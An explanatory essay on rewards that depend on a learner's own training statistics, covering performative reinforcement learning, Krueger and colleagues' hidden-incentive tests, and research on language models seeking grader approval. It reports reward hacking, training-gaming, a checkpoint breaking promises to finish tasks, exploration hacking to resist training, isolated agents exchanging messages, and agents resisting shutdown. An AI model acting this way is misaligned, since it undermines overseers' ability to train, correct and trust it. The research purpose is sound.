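# Rewards that depend on a learner's own training statistics, and whether the learner can game them

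## Rewards computed from a learner's own record, and what counts as gaming them

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that measures how well things went. Its policy is its rule for picking actions, usually a set of probabilities. An episode is one run from start to finish, and the return is the sum of its rewards. Most work also multiplies a reward k steps away by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies these terms to language models. There the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), the policy is the model itself, and an episode is one whole answer.

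The policy gradient is a common way to train a policy. After the agent acts and receives a return, the training program adjusts the policy's parameters, θ, to make those actions more probable in proportion to the reward that followed them. REINFORCE, the simplest version, uses the sampled episode's return without modification.

In many tasks the reward arrives only at the end, as when a checker marks a finished answer right or wrong, so the learner gets little feedback before then. Designers use reward shaping to guide learning along the way, by adding something to the task reward or rescaling it. Only some additions provably leave the best policy unchanged.

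In the textbook setting, the rule that turns behaviour into reward stays fixed while the agent learns. Some training schemes instead compute part of the reward from a training statistic, a number that summarises the learner's own past or concurrent behaviour. A familiar example is the bonus for rarely visited states. The training program counts the agent's visits to each state, N, and adds β/√N to the reward, where β sets the weight of the bonus. *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives* (2023) also describes a stricter version, which gives 1 for the first visit to a state and 0 for every later visit. In both versions, the reward rule changes over time only because the visit counts do.

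### Four choices for the designer

What to count is the obvious choice: actions, states, correct answers, broken rules. It fixes which behaviour moves the reward.

The designer must also pick a window, the stretch of behaviour over which the count runs. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) examines a bonus that counts over the agent's whole history so far. An observation that has already occurred N times earns a bonus of 1/√(N+1) when it occurs again, so the first sighting earns 1, the fourth 1/2 and the hundredth 1/10. Other windows cover a single episode, the last few hundred episodes, or a batch of answers that a model produces side by side. A longer window dilutes each act's effect on the statistic and spreads it over more time. This gives the statistic an inertia similar to the one that Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021) study in *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to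 Your Model*, where a population takes time to adapt to a predictive model, so today's data depend on both the current model and the population's previous state.

Whether the agent can observe the statistic also matters. If it can, the reward is again a fixed function of what the agent observes, and ordinary planning can take the record into account. Otherwise, the same action in the same state produces different rewards at different times, for no reason the agent can see. The agent could still infer the statistic from its rewards, or from knowledge of how its training works, but that is much harder.

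The remaining choice is whose reward the statistic changes. It may affect the same learner's later rewards, the rewards of other answers in the same batch, or the training of a successor model. A learner benefits from changing the statistic only if it receives the altered reward.

### The part of the gradient that ordinary training leaves out

Write τ for everything that happens in an episode, s for the training statistic and r(τ, s) for the return. The statistic depends on how the policy behaves, and the policy depends on θ, so s is itself a function of θ. The expected reward is then

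J(θ) = Σ π(τ; θ) · r(τ, s(θ)),

where the sum runs over all possible episodes and π(τ; θ) is the probability of episode τ under the policy. The parameters appear in two places, and the product rule of calculus gives two terms:

∇J(θ) = E[ r(τ, s) · ∇log π(τ; θ) ] + E[ ∂r(τ, s)/∂s ] · ∇s(θ).

The direct part, on the left, measures how the expected reward changes when the policy makes some episodes more likely and others less likely, with the statistic s held fixed. The part on the right measures the effect of the policy through s. Changing the policy changes the record, which changes the reward for every episode.

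An ordinary policy gradient computes only the direct part because the proof of its underlying theorem assumes that neither the reward nor the environment's transition probabilities depend on θ (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026). *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) states a more general theorem for a quantity that may contain θ, and recovers the usual formula by noting that the return normally does not. In *Performative Policy Gradient*, Basu, Das and colleagues (2025) prove a version for environments that respond to the policy. It has two additional terms, one for the shift in rewards and one for the shift in transition probabilities. Using a training statistic in the reward adds the first term, and adds the second only if the statistic also changes what happens in the environment.

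A designer who wanted the full gradient could often have it cheaply. Suppose s is the average of some count c(τ), such as the number of times the agent chose a certain action in the episode. The same trick that yields the policy gradient then gives ∇s = E[ c(τ) · ∇log π(τ; θ) ], and the two terms merge:

∇J(θ) = E[ ( r(τ, s) + λ · c(τ) ) · ∇log π(τ; θ) ], with λ = E[ ∂r(τ, s)/∂s ].

So a far-sighted learner, whose updates account for how its behaviour changes the statistic, is equivalent here to an ordinary learner with a corrected reward. The correction raises or lowers the reward for each act according to how the act affects the record. A myopic learner takes the statistic as given and trains on r alone.

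The formula assumes that the statistic has caught up with the current policy and that the reward varies smoothly with the statistic. Neither holds exactly in practice, because records lag and some rewards jump when a rate crosses a threshold. If the statistic's window fits inside one episode, and the learner credits each action with all the reward that follows, the return already includes an early action's effect on later rewards, and an ordinary policy gradient accounts for it without correction.

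### A worked example

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions, A and B, and let p be the fraction of its past choices that were A. Action A pays 3 − 2p and action B pays 2 − 2p. If the agent keeps choosing A with the same probability, p settles at that probability, and the average reward per choice is p(3 − 2p) + (1 − p)(2 − 2p) = 2 − p.

| Past frequency of A (p) | A pays | B pays | Average reward if p persists |
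|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In every row, A's reward is exactly 1 higher than B's. A myopic learner therefore shifts toward A whatever its record, until p = 1, where it receives 1 per choice. Its reward falls steadily along the way. A far-sighted learner also counts how choosing A lowers later rewards. Each action's reward falls by 2 for each unit of p, so λ = −2, and the corrected rewards are 1 − 2p for A and 2 − 2p for B. The far-sighted learner therefore chooses B and receives 2 per choice.

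In the two-part derivative, raising the probability of A contributes +1 through the direct part and −2 through the statistic. These sum to −1, the slope of 2 − p.

Suppose p covers only the last W choices. How far ahead a learner must look to prefer B then depends on W. One extra A raises the immediate reward by 1 and lowers the reward at each of the next W choices by 2/W, whichever action the learner takes then. Without discounting, the reductions add up to 2, so B is clearly better. With W = 100 and a discount factor of 0.99, the total reduction is about 1.26, and B is still better. With a discount factor of 0.9, it is only about 0.18, and A is better. A is also better at 0.99 if W is 1,000, because most of the reduction then falls too far in the future to count. In these last two cases, a learner that takes full account of its effect on the record still chooses A, just as a myopic learner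 would.

### Stable policies and optimal policies

A related literature has names for the two end points. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, studied models whose predictions change what they predict. For example, a bank that judges a borrower risky charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A model is performatively stable if no other model would have lower error on the data that the first model produces. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest error when each model is judged on the data it would produce. Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, applied the same distinction to policies. A policy is stable if no other policy would earn more in the environment that the first policy induces. It is optimal if it earns the most when each policy is judged in the environment it would induce.

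For the A/B example, let x be the probability with which the agent now chooses A and p the record. The expected reward is 2 − 2p + x. If p is held fixed, x = 1 is always best, so the only stable policy is to choose A every time. If p follows x, the reward becomes 2 − x, which is highest at x = 0, so the optimal policy is always to choose B. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) explains that the data a stable predictive model induces cannot refute the model's optimality. The same is true of the agent that always chooses A. With p = 1, it can get 1 for A or 0 for B, and its data never include the reward of 2 that a different record would make possible.

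The amount of reward a stable policy gives up varies a great deal from case to case. Mandal and colleagues give a small example with one state and two actions, a and b. If the policy plays a with probability θ, then a gives a reward of 1/2 − εθ and b gives 1/2 + εθ, for some positive ε below 1/4. Always playing b is stable and earns 1/2 per step. Playing a a quarter of the time earns 1/2 + ε/8 per step, because playing a some of the time raises the reward for b, but this gain is less than 1/32. In the A/B example, the stable policy gives up half of the available reward.

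Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable and optimal models lie close together under certain conditions, chiefly that the error function curves strongly enough (strong convexity) and that the data do not react too sharply to the model. The guarantee does not cover the A/B example, because its reward is linear in the agent's choice when the record is held fixed. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a case where the conditions fail and methods for finding stable points converge on the worst available model, as the myopic learner above does. In a simple example from *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021), gradient steps that leave out the second part settle at twice the optimal parameter value, while complete retraining after each deployment can alternate between two extremes and never reach a stable point.

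Policy gradients have a further limit, because they improve a policy through small changes and can miss a better policy that is very different. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes local stability, where no small change to the policy looks like an improvement, from global stability, where no other policy does. Both definitions ignore the effect that the alternative policy would itself have on the environment. His algorithm reaches local stability however abruptly the environment responds, provided the learner can draw at random from a mixture of policies. This is reassuring for rewards that jump at a threshold. But he also constructs an environment where local stability is attainable and every mixture stays a fixed distance short of global stability.

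There is some experimental evidence that including the omitted terms helps. Basu and colleagues tested their method on an 8 × 8 grid where one agent steers and a second agent, whose behaviour responds immediately to the first agent's policy, can override it. Over 1,000 rounds and 20 random seeds, the policy trained with their method reached a value of about 18. A leading method that targets stability reached about 5, and an older one stayed near 0, with its behaviour hardly changing between rounds. The accompanying theorem deserves less weight because it only guarantees a result within roughly 1/(1 − γ) of the best, which is also about the largest possible return when rewards are of order one.

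Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, instead seek the optimum by trying slightly different policies and comparing the results to estimate the slope. This comparison captures both parts of the derivative at once and doesn't require a formula for how the environment responds. The designer of a training statistic is in a better position than either group because they wrote the formula themselves.

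### When moving the statistic is gaming

The optimal policy is not necessarily the one the designer wanted. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate their definitions with a forecaster of biased coins, where a more confident forecast pushes the coin further from fifty-fifty. If we set both the built-in bias and the response strength in their formulas to 0.2, the stable forecaster predicts heads with 75% probability, and the coin lands heads 75% of the time. The optimal forecaster predicts about 83%, and the coin lands heads about 77% of the time. The optimal forecaster has a lower squared error because its exaggeration makes the coin easier to predict, but a designer who wanted honest forecasts would prefer the stable one.

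Gaming means raising the reward by changing the statistic in a way that does not serve the task the designer intended. The idea owes much to Goodhart's law. In the 1970s, the economist Charles Goodhart observed of monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone uses them for control. The law is popularly restated as saying that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Machine learning researchers call it specification gaming when a system satisfies its objective as written without achieving the intended purpose, and reward hacking when a policy exploits shortcuts that the reward allows.

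*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a news recommender whose designers score it on how accurately it predicts clicks. It can improve its score by getting better at prediction, or by changing who uses the service or what they like until clicks are easy to predict. The designers wanted the first, but the score rewards both. Although the reward creates an incentive for the second method, a given learning algorithm may not discover it.

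But designers often want the learner to influence the statistic. Krueger and colleagues mention a system that warns drivers of imminent collisions. When it works, the drivers brake and its predictions turn out false. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) makes the same observation about forecasts of illness that lead to timely prevention. A bonus for rarely visited states is supposed to make the agent visit them and so use up the bonus, and a penalty tied to the rate of violations is supposed to lower that rate. No one would object to the learner changing its own record in either case.

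In the A/B example, whether an agent is gaming the reward depends on why the designer subtracted 2p from both payments. If the reason was that heavy use of A wears something out, the agent that chooses B is doing the task as intended, and the myopic agent is failing at it. If A is simply the better action and the designer subtracted 2p to keep the rewards on a convenient scale, the agent that always chooses B is gaming the scale, and the myopic agent is doing the right thing for a lower reward. The payments are the same in both cases, so they can't be used to work out which purpose the designer had.

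Much of what people call gaming involves no intent. Training makes behaviour more probable when reward follows it, so if actions that skew the learner's record happen to increase reward, the learner comes to take them more often. This can happen even if nothing in the policy represents the statistic.

To manipulate its reward deliberately, a policy must also have some model of how the record affects the reward, and must choose actions for their effect on the record. An experimenter could, at least in principle, distinguish this from blind selection by changing the reward formula and telling the agent before any further training. A deliberate manipulator would change its behavior at once, whereas a policy with a merely selected habit would keep the habit until training on the new rewards gradually removed it.

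Sometimes the statistic is a poor measure from the start. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* examines an objective that rewards an agent for spreading its time widely over different states, as a proxy for learning about its surroundings. In a three-state example, every optimal policy takes the agent to a source of uninformative randomness and keeps it there. The agent sees varied states but learns nothing. Hiding the statistic from the agent would not fix this, because the problem is the designer's choice of what to measure.

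## Which learners act on the incentive to shift their own statistics

Whether a learner acts on the incentive to shift its own training statistic depends on how its learning algorithm assigns credit. In 2020, Krueger and colleagues published what they believed to be the first method for checking whether a learner does so. Their learners are tiny by current standards, but the mechanisms they isolated come from the learning rules and depend little on the learners' size.

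Krueger and colleagues distinguish between incentives that are present, revealed and pursued. An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would raise the learner's performance. It is revealed to a learner that would come to perform the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training, and hidden from a learner that would not. A learner pursues the incentive if it performs the behaviour. A learner may fail to pursue a revealed incentive because it is too small, trains too briefly or misses the behaviour by chance. This makes hidden incentives hard to identify in a complicated environment, where a learner may not perform the behaviour because it is too difficult to learn. Krueger and colleagues therefore built environments so simple that a learner would almost certainly pursue any incentive revealed to it. They call these unit tests, after the small checks that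 programmers run on single pieces of code.

### A game against one's own last move

The reinforcement learning test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In this version, the agent's own previous action takes the place of the other player's move.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
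|---|---|---|
| Defect | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting gives 1/2 more reward than cooperating in either row, so it is the myopic choice. But it also lowers the next reward by 1, whatever the agent does then. An agent that always defects receives −1/2 per step, and one that always cooperates receives 0. This is the A/B example with the window cut to a single choice, so the stable policy is to always defect even though always cooperating is optimal.

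Krueger and colleagues test whether a learner that is meant to be myopic stays myopic. The myopic choice is to defect, so an agent fails if it cooperates more often than it defects. The policy has one parameter, θ, initially drawn from a standard normal distribution, and a sigmoid turns θ into the probability of defecting. The agent observes nothing, so it can't respond to its previous action. It learns by REINFORCE with a discount factor of 0, which counts only the reward at the current step.

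Agents trained this way passed, and cooperation almost never took hold. The update rule explains why. Let c be 1 if the agent cooperates now and 0 if it defects, and let c′ be the same for its previous action. The table is then equivalent to

r = c′ − c/2 − 1/2.

REINFORCE multiplies r by ∇log π(c), the direction that makes the current action more probable. While θ stays fixed, the previous and current actions are independent draws from the same policy, so c′ carries no information about c. If x is the probability of cooperating, the contribution of the previous action averages to

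E[ c′ · ∇log π(c) ] = x · E[ ∇log π(c) ] = 0.

Only the loss from cooperating contributes to the average update, which is −½∇x, towards defection. A fixed policy's average reward is (x − 1)/2, whose gradient is +½∇x, so REINFORCE moves in exactly the opposite direction from the one that would raise total reward. In practice θ changes a little after every step, so neighbouring actions are weakly correlated, but the correlation seems to have been too weak to matter in these experiments.

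### Adding an outer loop

An outer loop is a second optimiser that selects or tunes learners by their results over many updates. Krueger and colleagues used population-based training, which tunes settings such as the learning rate by running many learners in parallel and ranking them every T steps. Copies of the best fifth, including their parameters and settings, then replace the worst fifth, and every learner's settings change at random. In these experiments, the ranking used only the reward on the last step of each interval. The reward table and the myopic learner inside the loop stayed the same.

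Agents trained with this outer loop often cooperated. Krueger and colleagues tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents, and found more failures with larger populations and shorter intervals. A large population is more likely to contain an outlier that cooperates a lot and profits from it, and short intervals give the outer loop more chances to copy that outlier.

The same thing happened in a test without actions or rewards. A learner had to predict two random numbers, both with a mean of zero, so the best guess for each was 0. If it guessed above 0.5 for one of them, the other lost all its variance on the next step and became perfectly predictable. Such a guess adds at least 0.25 to the current squared error, but it reduces the total error if it removes more variance than the error it adds. Ordinary gradient descent learned to guess 0. When population-based training was added, the guesses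 often rose.

These results are a problem for a designer who relies on an incentive staying hidden. Tuning the learning rate is routine and doesn't look like a change to the objective, but it made a learner that had behaved as intended do the opposite under the same rewards.

One explanation is that the outer loop works over a longer time-scale than the learner inside it. If an interval lasts ten steps, cooperation on the ninth raises the reward on the tenth, which decides the ranking. But this explanation doesn't cover why agents also cooperated when the interval was one step (T = 1) and they were ranked after every step.

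The other explanation is that an agent's successive actions are correlated. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too, so policies that favour cooperation tend to be in a position to collect a good reward. The advantage of a good starting position cancels out in REINFORCE, which credits the action just taken, but not in population-based training, which copies whole policies.

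Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with five agents that always cooperate, each receiving 0. One switches to defection and receives 1/2, so the outer loop copies it over another agent. On the next step the copy also receives 1/2, because its environment still holds a record of cooperation. The original defector's environment now holds a record of defection, so that agent receives −1/2, less than the cooperators' 0, and the outer loop overwrites it next. If we apply the same rule for a few more steps, with no new switches, neither defector's environment has a record of cooperation left, and cooperators replace them both.

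Krueger and colleagues ran a separate control for each of the two causes. To test the time-scale, they replaced population-based training with an outer REINFORCE learner that maximised total reward over the last T steps. Agents then cooperated only when T was greater than 1, as the time-scale explanation predicts. To test the correlation, they removed the outer loop and changed the learner.

### Cooperation without an outer loop

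Q-learning estimates how much each action is worth, called its Q-value, and mostly takes the action with the higher Q-value. With a discount factor of 0, an action's Q-value is the average reward that has followed it so far. The agent in this control acted at random a tenth of the time. In three of the five runs shown in the main results, it cooperated 80–90% of the time.

If each action were equally likely to follow a cooperation or a defection, defecting would average a reward of 0 and cooperating −1/2, so the agent would defect. But a Q-learner acts in streaks, getting mostly −1/2 while it defects and mostly 0 while it cooperates. Its averages therefore give too much weight to the rewards for repeating an action, which can make the Q-values equal. This balance may then maintain itself. When the average for defection rises slightly above the average for cooperation, the agent starts defecting.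 Its first defection earns 1/2, but each further one in the streak earns −1/2, so the average soon falls and the agent returns to cooperating.

The appendix makes this result look considerably weaker. Only 10 of 30 agents came to cooperate most of the time, even after the experimenters gave them all one artificial memory of defecting for a reward of −1/2 and set the initial record to cooperation. Without these starting conditions, every agent learned to defect. In the 10 cooperating agents, both Q-values hovered around −0.07. In the other 20, they settled near −0.45 for defection and −0.92 for cooperation. The experiment shows that correlation can sustain cooperation once something has started it. The behaviour still appeared in runs of 50,000 steps, compared with 3,000 originally, though Krueger and colleagues had no proof that it would last for ever.

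A later theorem helps to explain why the Q-values never separated. Bell and colleagues (2021), cited in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), studied environments whose rewards or transitions depend directly on the policy. They proved that learners which act on estimated action values can converge only to ratifiable policies, and may fail to converge to the optimal one. A policy is ratifiable, roughly, if an agent that knew it was following the policy would see no better action. Always cooperating fails this condition, because an agent that always cooperates would receive 1/2 for defecting and 0 for cooperating again. Krueger's setting differs slightly because the reward depends on the last action taken and not on the policy itself, but its Q-learners did hover around cooperation without settling on it. The 2026 paper instead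 builds agents that, in small decision problems, compare whole policies by their expected reward in the worst environment the agents still consider possible, and this comparison can include each policy's effect on the reward.

### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping as a remedy, which separates a learner from the consequences of its own record. It runs N learners in N copies of the environment and moves each learner to another copy at every step, in a fixed rotation. A learner that cooperates leaves a favourable record for the next learner in that copy, and inherits whatever record the previous learner left in the copy it moves to. The outer loop ranks learners against one another, so a learner that gives up reward to increase another's falls in the ranking. If N is larger than the interval T between rankings, no learner returns to a copy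 before the next ranking.

Swapping worked by changing who received the reward. In most settings, it reduced cooperation to nearly the level of plain REINFORCE. The main exception was a population of 10 with an interval of 1, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Swapping also worked on Q-learning, where no agent came to cooperate most of the time, even from the rigged start. The outer loop revealed the incentive even though the agents never observed their previous action, a precaution that some reward schemes depend on.

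The method assumes that nothing passes between the copies. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents which were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged messages. Simple learners like those in the unit tests could not do this, but agents that communicate could in principle agree to leave one another good records. The method also has a difficulty when all the learners are copies of one model, as is common in training language models, because a learner that leaves a good record for the next occupant is helping its own policy.

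### The simulated news recommender

Krueger and colleagues then tried the same comparison in a less artificial setting, a simulated news recommender. The simulation has ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step it draws a user, with loyal types more likely to appear. The recommender, a small neural network, puts one article at the top of the page and is scored on whether it predicted which article the user clicks. Showing an article raises the user type's loyalty in proportion to that type's interest in the article, and slightly increases that type's interest in the topic. Types whose interests the recommender serves well therefore come back more often, and an audience with fewer types is easier to predict.

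The audience in this simulation changes under any recommender, by design. The experiment tested whether an outer loop would make the change faster or larger. Over 20 trials, with 20 learners and an interval of 10 steps, population-based training improved accuracy sooner, made user interests drift faster and further, and changed the mix of users faster. The audience typically collapsed to a single type within a few hundred steps.

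Greater accuracy alone might make a recommender cause more change, so Krueger and colleagues also compared the two training methods at equal accuracy. Population-based training was associated with less change than ordinary training below 60% accuracy, and with more change above it. The researchers take this to mean that only a fairly strong predictor can exploit the incentive. The control is sensible, but the results come from one crude simulation and held only when users began evenly spread across types and loyalty changed faster than interests.

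Context swapping did not help here. It had no clear effect on the size or speed of the changes under population-based training, and it mainly slowed learning without population-based training. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to differences that develop between the copies of the environment. One copy may end up with an audience of sports fans and another with followers of politics, and a learner that moves between them has to handle both. In the prisoner's dilemma, the best myopic action was the same in every copy. Any training statistic that changes what the agent should do next, and not only how much reward it gets, is likely to cause the same problem.

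### The stretch of time that training covers

A discount factor of 0 did not make these learners reliably myopic. From such cases, Carlsmith (2023), in *Two concepts of an "episode"*, draws a more general distinction between the intuitive episode and the incentivised episode. The intuitive episode is whatever natural unit the designer has chosen to reward, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. The incentivised episode is the period over which training directly pressures a model to care about the consequences of its actions. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, the incentivised episode can last at most six months, because no update responds to anything after 1 July, and it may be much shorter.

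In Carlsmith's version of the dilemma, an agent can take 1 for itself today or give 10 to tomorrow's agent. If the designer calls each day an episode, an ordinary policy gradient will, as far as he can tell, train the agent to take the 1, so the intuitive and incentivised episodes coincide. An outer loop can lengthen the incentivised episode even if the designer still calls each day an episode. For example, 1,000 agents play 100 games of StarCraft each, learning as they go, and the designer keeps the agent that does best in the last game. This creates some selection pressure for agents to do anything in the first 99 games that improves their result in the last one. Researchers who try several algorithms and keep the best also form a kind of outer loop, though Carlsmith expects its pressure to be far weaker than that of gradient descent.

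Even without an outer loop, training can optimize over a longer span than the apparent episode, which for a language model might seem to be a single next-token prediction. The usual architecture lets later predictions reuse computation done at earlier positions, so training pushes the model to do work at one token that helps it predict tokens several positions later.

Carlsmith is somewhat unsure about policy gradients. An agent that can't tell whether yesterday's agent was generous will sometimes find itself in an unexpectedly good episode. An algorithm that strengthens actions in proportion to how far the reward exceeds expectations might then reinforce the generosity that made the episode good. The REINFORCE calculation above suggests that it does not, at least on average and while the policy stays fixed. The unexpected reward reinforces whatever the agent did today, and today's action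 is no more likely to be generous after a generous action yesterday than after a selfish one. This argument fails if the policy changes quickly or the agent has a memory, because the actions are then no longer independent.

Carlsmith observes that designers tend to choose episodes that end with the environment resetting, or in which actions have no obvious effect on other episodes. A success rate over the last few hundred episodes breaks both conditions, because the record carries over after each reset and affects later rewards. The designer then has to work out from the algorithm whether any update credits an action for its effect on the record, and ideally test the answer.

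The incentivised episode limits only what training rewards directly. Suppose training rewards a model for the gold coins it collects within ten minutes. The model might acquire the goal of collecting as many coins as possible over all time, which earns the same reward during those ten minutes. Training would not push the model to drop that goal, even though it doesn't directly reward coins collected later. Carlsmith also concedes that his definition becomes unclear in some cases, for example when a supervisor rewards a model today for actions expected to bring profit in ten years. A commenter on the essay goes further and calls the concept confused, arguing that it turns claims about what training is unlikely to produce into claims about what it cannot produce by definition.

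### Whether training on reward produces a model that pursues reward

None of the learners above has a model of the process that produces its reward, but a language model might. It could recognise that it is in training, work out how the reward is computed, and choose answers that score well. Researchers call this training-gaming. If the reward included a statistic of the model's own record, a model that games its training could shift that statistic on purpose.

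Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reinforcement learning does not generally produce reward optimisers, which he defines as agents that would reliably choose reward without the completed task over the completed task without reward. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The update strengthens the computations that led to the act, which concerned rubbish, bins and how to grip things. It strengthens thoughts about the button only if the robot already had them and they already influenced what it did. A robot that later learns what the button does still has no motive to press it, because its training built habits about rubbish.

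Turner argues that selecting for high reward does not necessarily produce agents that aim at reward, because training selects just as strongly for everything that reliably goes along with it. For example, if agents earn reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object in sight, an agent that likes red objects does as well as one that wants reward. Similarly, evolution selected for reproductive fitness, but people mostly care about other things. Turner accepts that some algorithms provably find the highest reward wherever it lies, but the proofs assume conditions, such as extensive exploration of every option, that no agent in the real world could safely meet.

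Turner limits the argument to policy gradient methods that don't learn a model of the world, which include the methods most often used on language models. He says the argument might fail when a learner trains on many different tasks. Such training could reinforce thinking about reward, because reward is common to all the tasks, while habits specific to one task are useful only on that task. He says it might also fail for pretrained language models, which start with different computations from an untrained network, but he had not yet analysed that case.

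The case for training-gaming builds on these two points. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that a strategy of working out what is rewarded by the grader, the process that scores the model's output, works in almost any training environment. Further training should therefore make models more likely to find this strategy. A model pretrained on human text may also have some idea of what a grader is before reinforcement learning starts, so the thoughts that Turner considers missing may be there to reinforce. Once a model has adopted the strategy, training may not remove it, because as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that aims for a high score gives the same answers as one that aims to do what the developers intend.

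### Evidence from language models

Højmark and colleagues, a team from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tried to tell the two kinds of model apart by changing what a model believes about its grader. They trained two copies of the model further on thousands of synthetic documents, such as invented news articles and company memos, using a different set for each copy. In one set, OpenAI's automated grader prefers one harmless coding style and OpenAI's leadership prefers another. The other set reverses the preferences. They then compared how often each copy used each style in its code. The documents describe these preferences but not how AI models behave, so a model can't simply imitate behavior it has read about.

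The reversal matters because simpler versions failed. When the documents described only one party's preference, models inferred that the others shared it, and their behaviour shifted by about the same amount whichever party the documents named. With opposed preferences, the method mostly identified the right party in models that the researchers had trained to please the grader, users or leadership. But the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four evaluations. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to how they trained that model, which had started out favouring the grader.

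They then applied the method to four checkpoints from the reinforcement learning that built the capabilities of OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the models' tendency to side with the grader increased over the run, whether the opposing party was users, the leadership or a fictional European law. The results changed much less when two parties other than the grader disagreed, so it is unlikely that later checkpoints were simply more suggestible. The increase was clear on two of the four main evaluations, and the evidence was mixed on the other two.

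The same method had a larger effect on honesty. In one task, a model had to promise its supervisor not to use a certain tool, then choose between keeping the promise and finishing the job. The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time after reading that the grader rewards completed tasks and the leadership wants honesty, and 9% of the time when those roles were reversed. An early checkpoint did so 40% and 24% of the time. Both early-checkpoint rates were well below its rate before it read any documents, probably because either set of documents made promises and honesty more prominent. The difference between the two conditions is therefore more informative than either rate alone.

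On one of the coding styles, models trained to cheat on coding tests shifted further towards the grader's preference than the same models without that training. The average shift was 33 percentage points in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and 86 points in a version trained to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, the shifts were 2 and 15 points.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model's behaviour depend on what it believes the grader wants, at least in coding tasks. It does not refute Turner, whose definition requires a model to choose reward over the task. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, and a model could follow the grader's preferences for either reason without ever making that choice. A model may also know or infer what a grader wants and treat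 that as its task specification.

Other evidence comes from what models write while they reason. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a study by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, examines reasoning about how a task is rewarded, graded or overseen that goes beyond the task description. Such reasoning became more common during parts of the capabilities training of o3 and newer models, in games as well as in evaluations of capability and alignment. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the rate at which a model showed awareness of being evaluated rose from 2% at an early checkpoint to 20.6% at a late one. The model sometimes speculated in its reasoning about what the scoring would reward.

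Later training can change the trend. In a discussion of *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, a commenter asked why the released o3 scored lower than two of its earlier checkpoints, and concluded that safety training between those checkpoints and the release probably explained it. The same discussion quotes Schoen and Nitishinskaya, who observed that reasoning about reward also increased when models received more capabilities training after their safety training, though they had not studied this in depth.

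*Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, an essay sharply sceptical of the metagaming study, questions how much the transcripts reveal, based on the study's published examples. In one, a late o3 checkpoint answers a question from a dataset designed to test what models know about their own situation. Such a question can prompt the model to consider whether it is being tested, so the example is weak evidence of what it does on ordinary tasks. Schoen and Nitishinskaya themselves do not consider such reasoning inherently harmful, but they think it is important because a model needs it to get around monitoring or training.

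Models can also reason about graders without writing it down. Højmark and colleagues cite two findings from Anthropic. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. When researchers suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader during training tasks, the model's behaviour changed and its reward fell, which suggests that the representation was helping it earn reward.

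In all of these cases the model reasons about how a grader will judge its current answer. To exploit a training statistic, it would also have to consider how that answer changes later rewards, and accept a lower reward now. Ordinary policy gradients train against this trade-off. In Krueger's game, cooperating earns 1/2 less at each step than defecting, so whenever a cooperating agent happens to defect, the update makes defection more likely, whatever its reasons for cooperating.

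But the update can push an agent towards defection only if the agent sometimes defects. With the sigmoid policy, the update's average size is proportional to x(1 − x), where x is again the probability of cooperating. This factor is 0.25 at x = 0.5, about 0.01 at x = 0.99, and zero for an agent that never defects. A model that understood this could keep a myopic algorithm from training away a far-sighted policy by not trying the alternative. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found in *Exploration Hacking* that language models can be trained to resist reinforcement learning by controlling what they explore, and that current models sometimes reason about doing so when they know enough about their training.

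## The DReST reward, which pays less for choices already made often

Krueger and colleagues tied rewards to an agent's record and tested whether the agent would ignore the connection. The DReST reward (Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories) instead relies on the agent responding to that connection. The training program counts how often the agent has chosen to run for a given length of time, and gives smaller rewards for lengths it has chosen often. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) introduced the reward in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* as a way to train agents that do not resist being shut down.

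### An agent with no preference about when it is shut down

An agent can usually achieve more of its goal by running longer, so training may produce agents that try to prevent their own shutdown. Researchers call avoiding this the shutdown problem. Thornley and colleagues propose training agents to care how well they do in the time they have, but to have no preference about how long they run.

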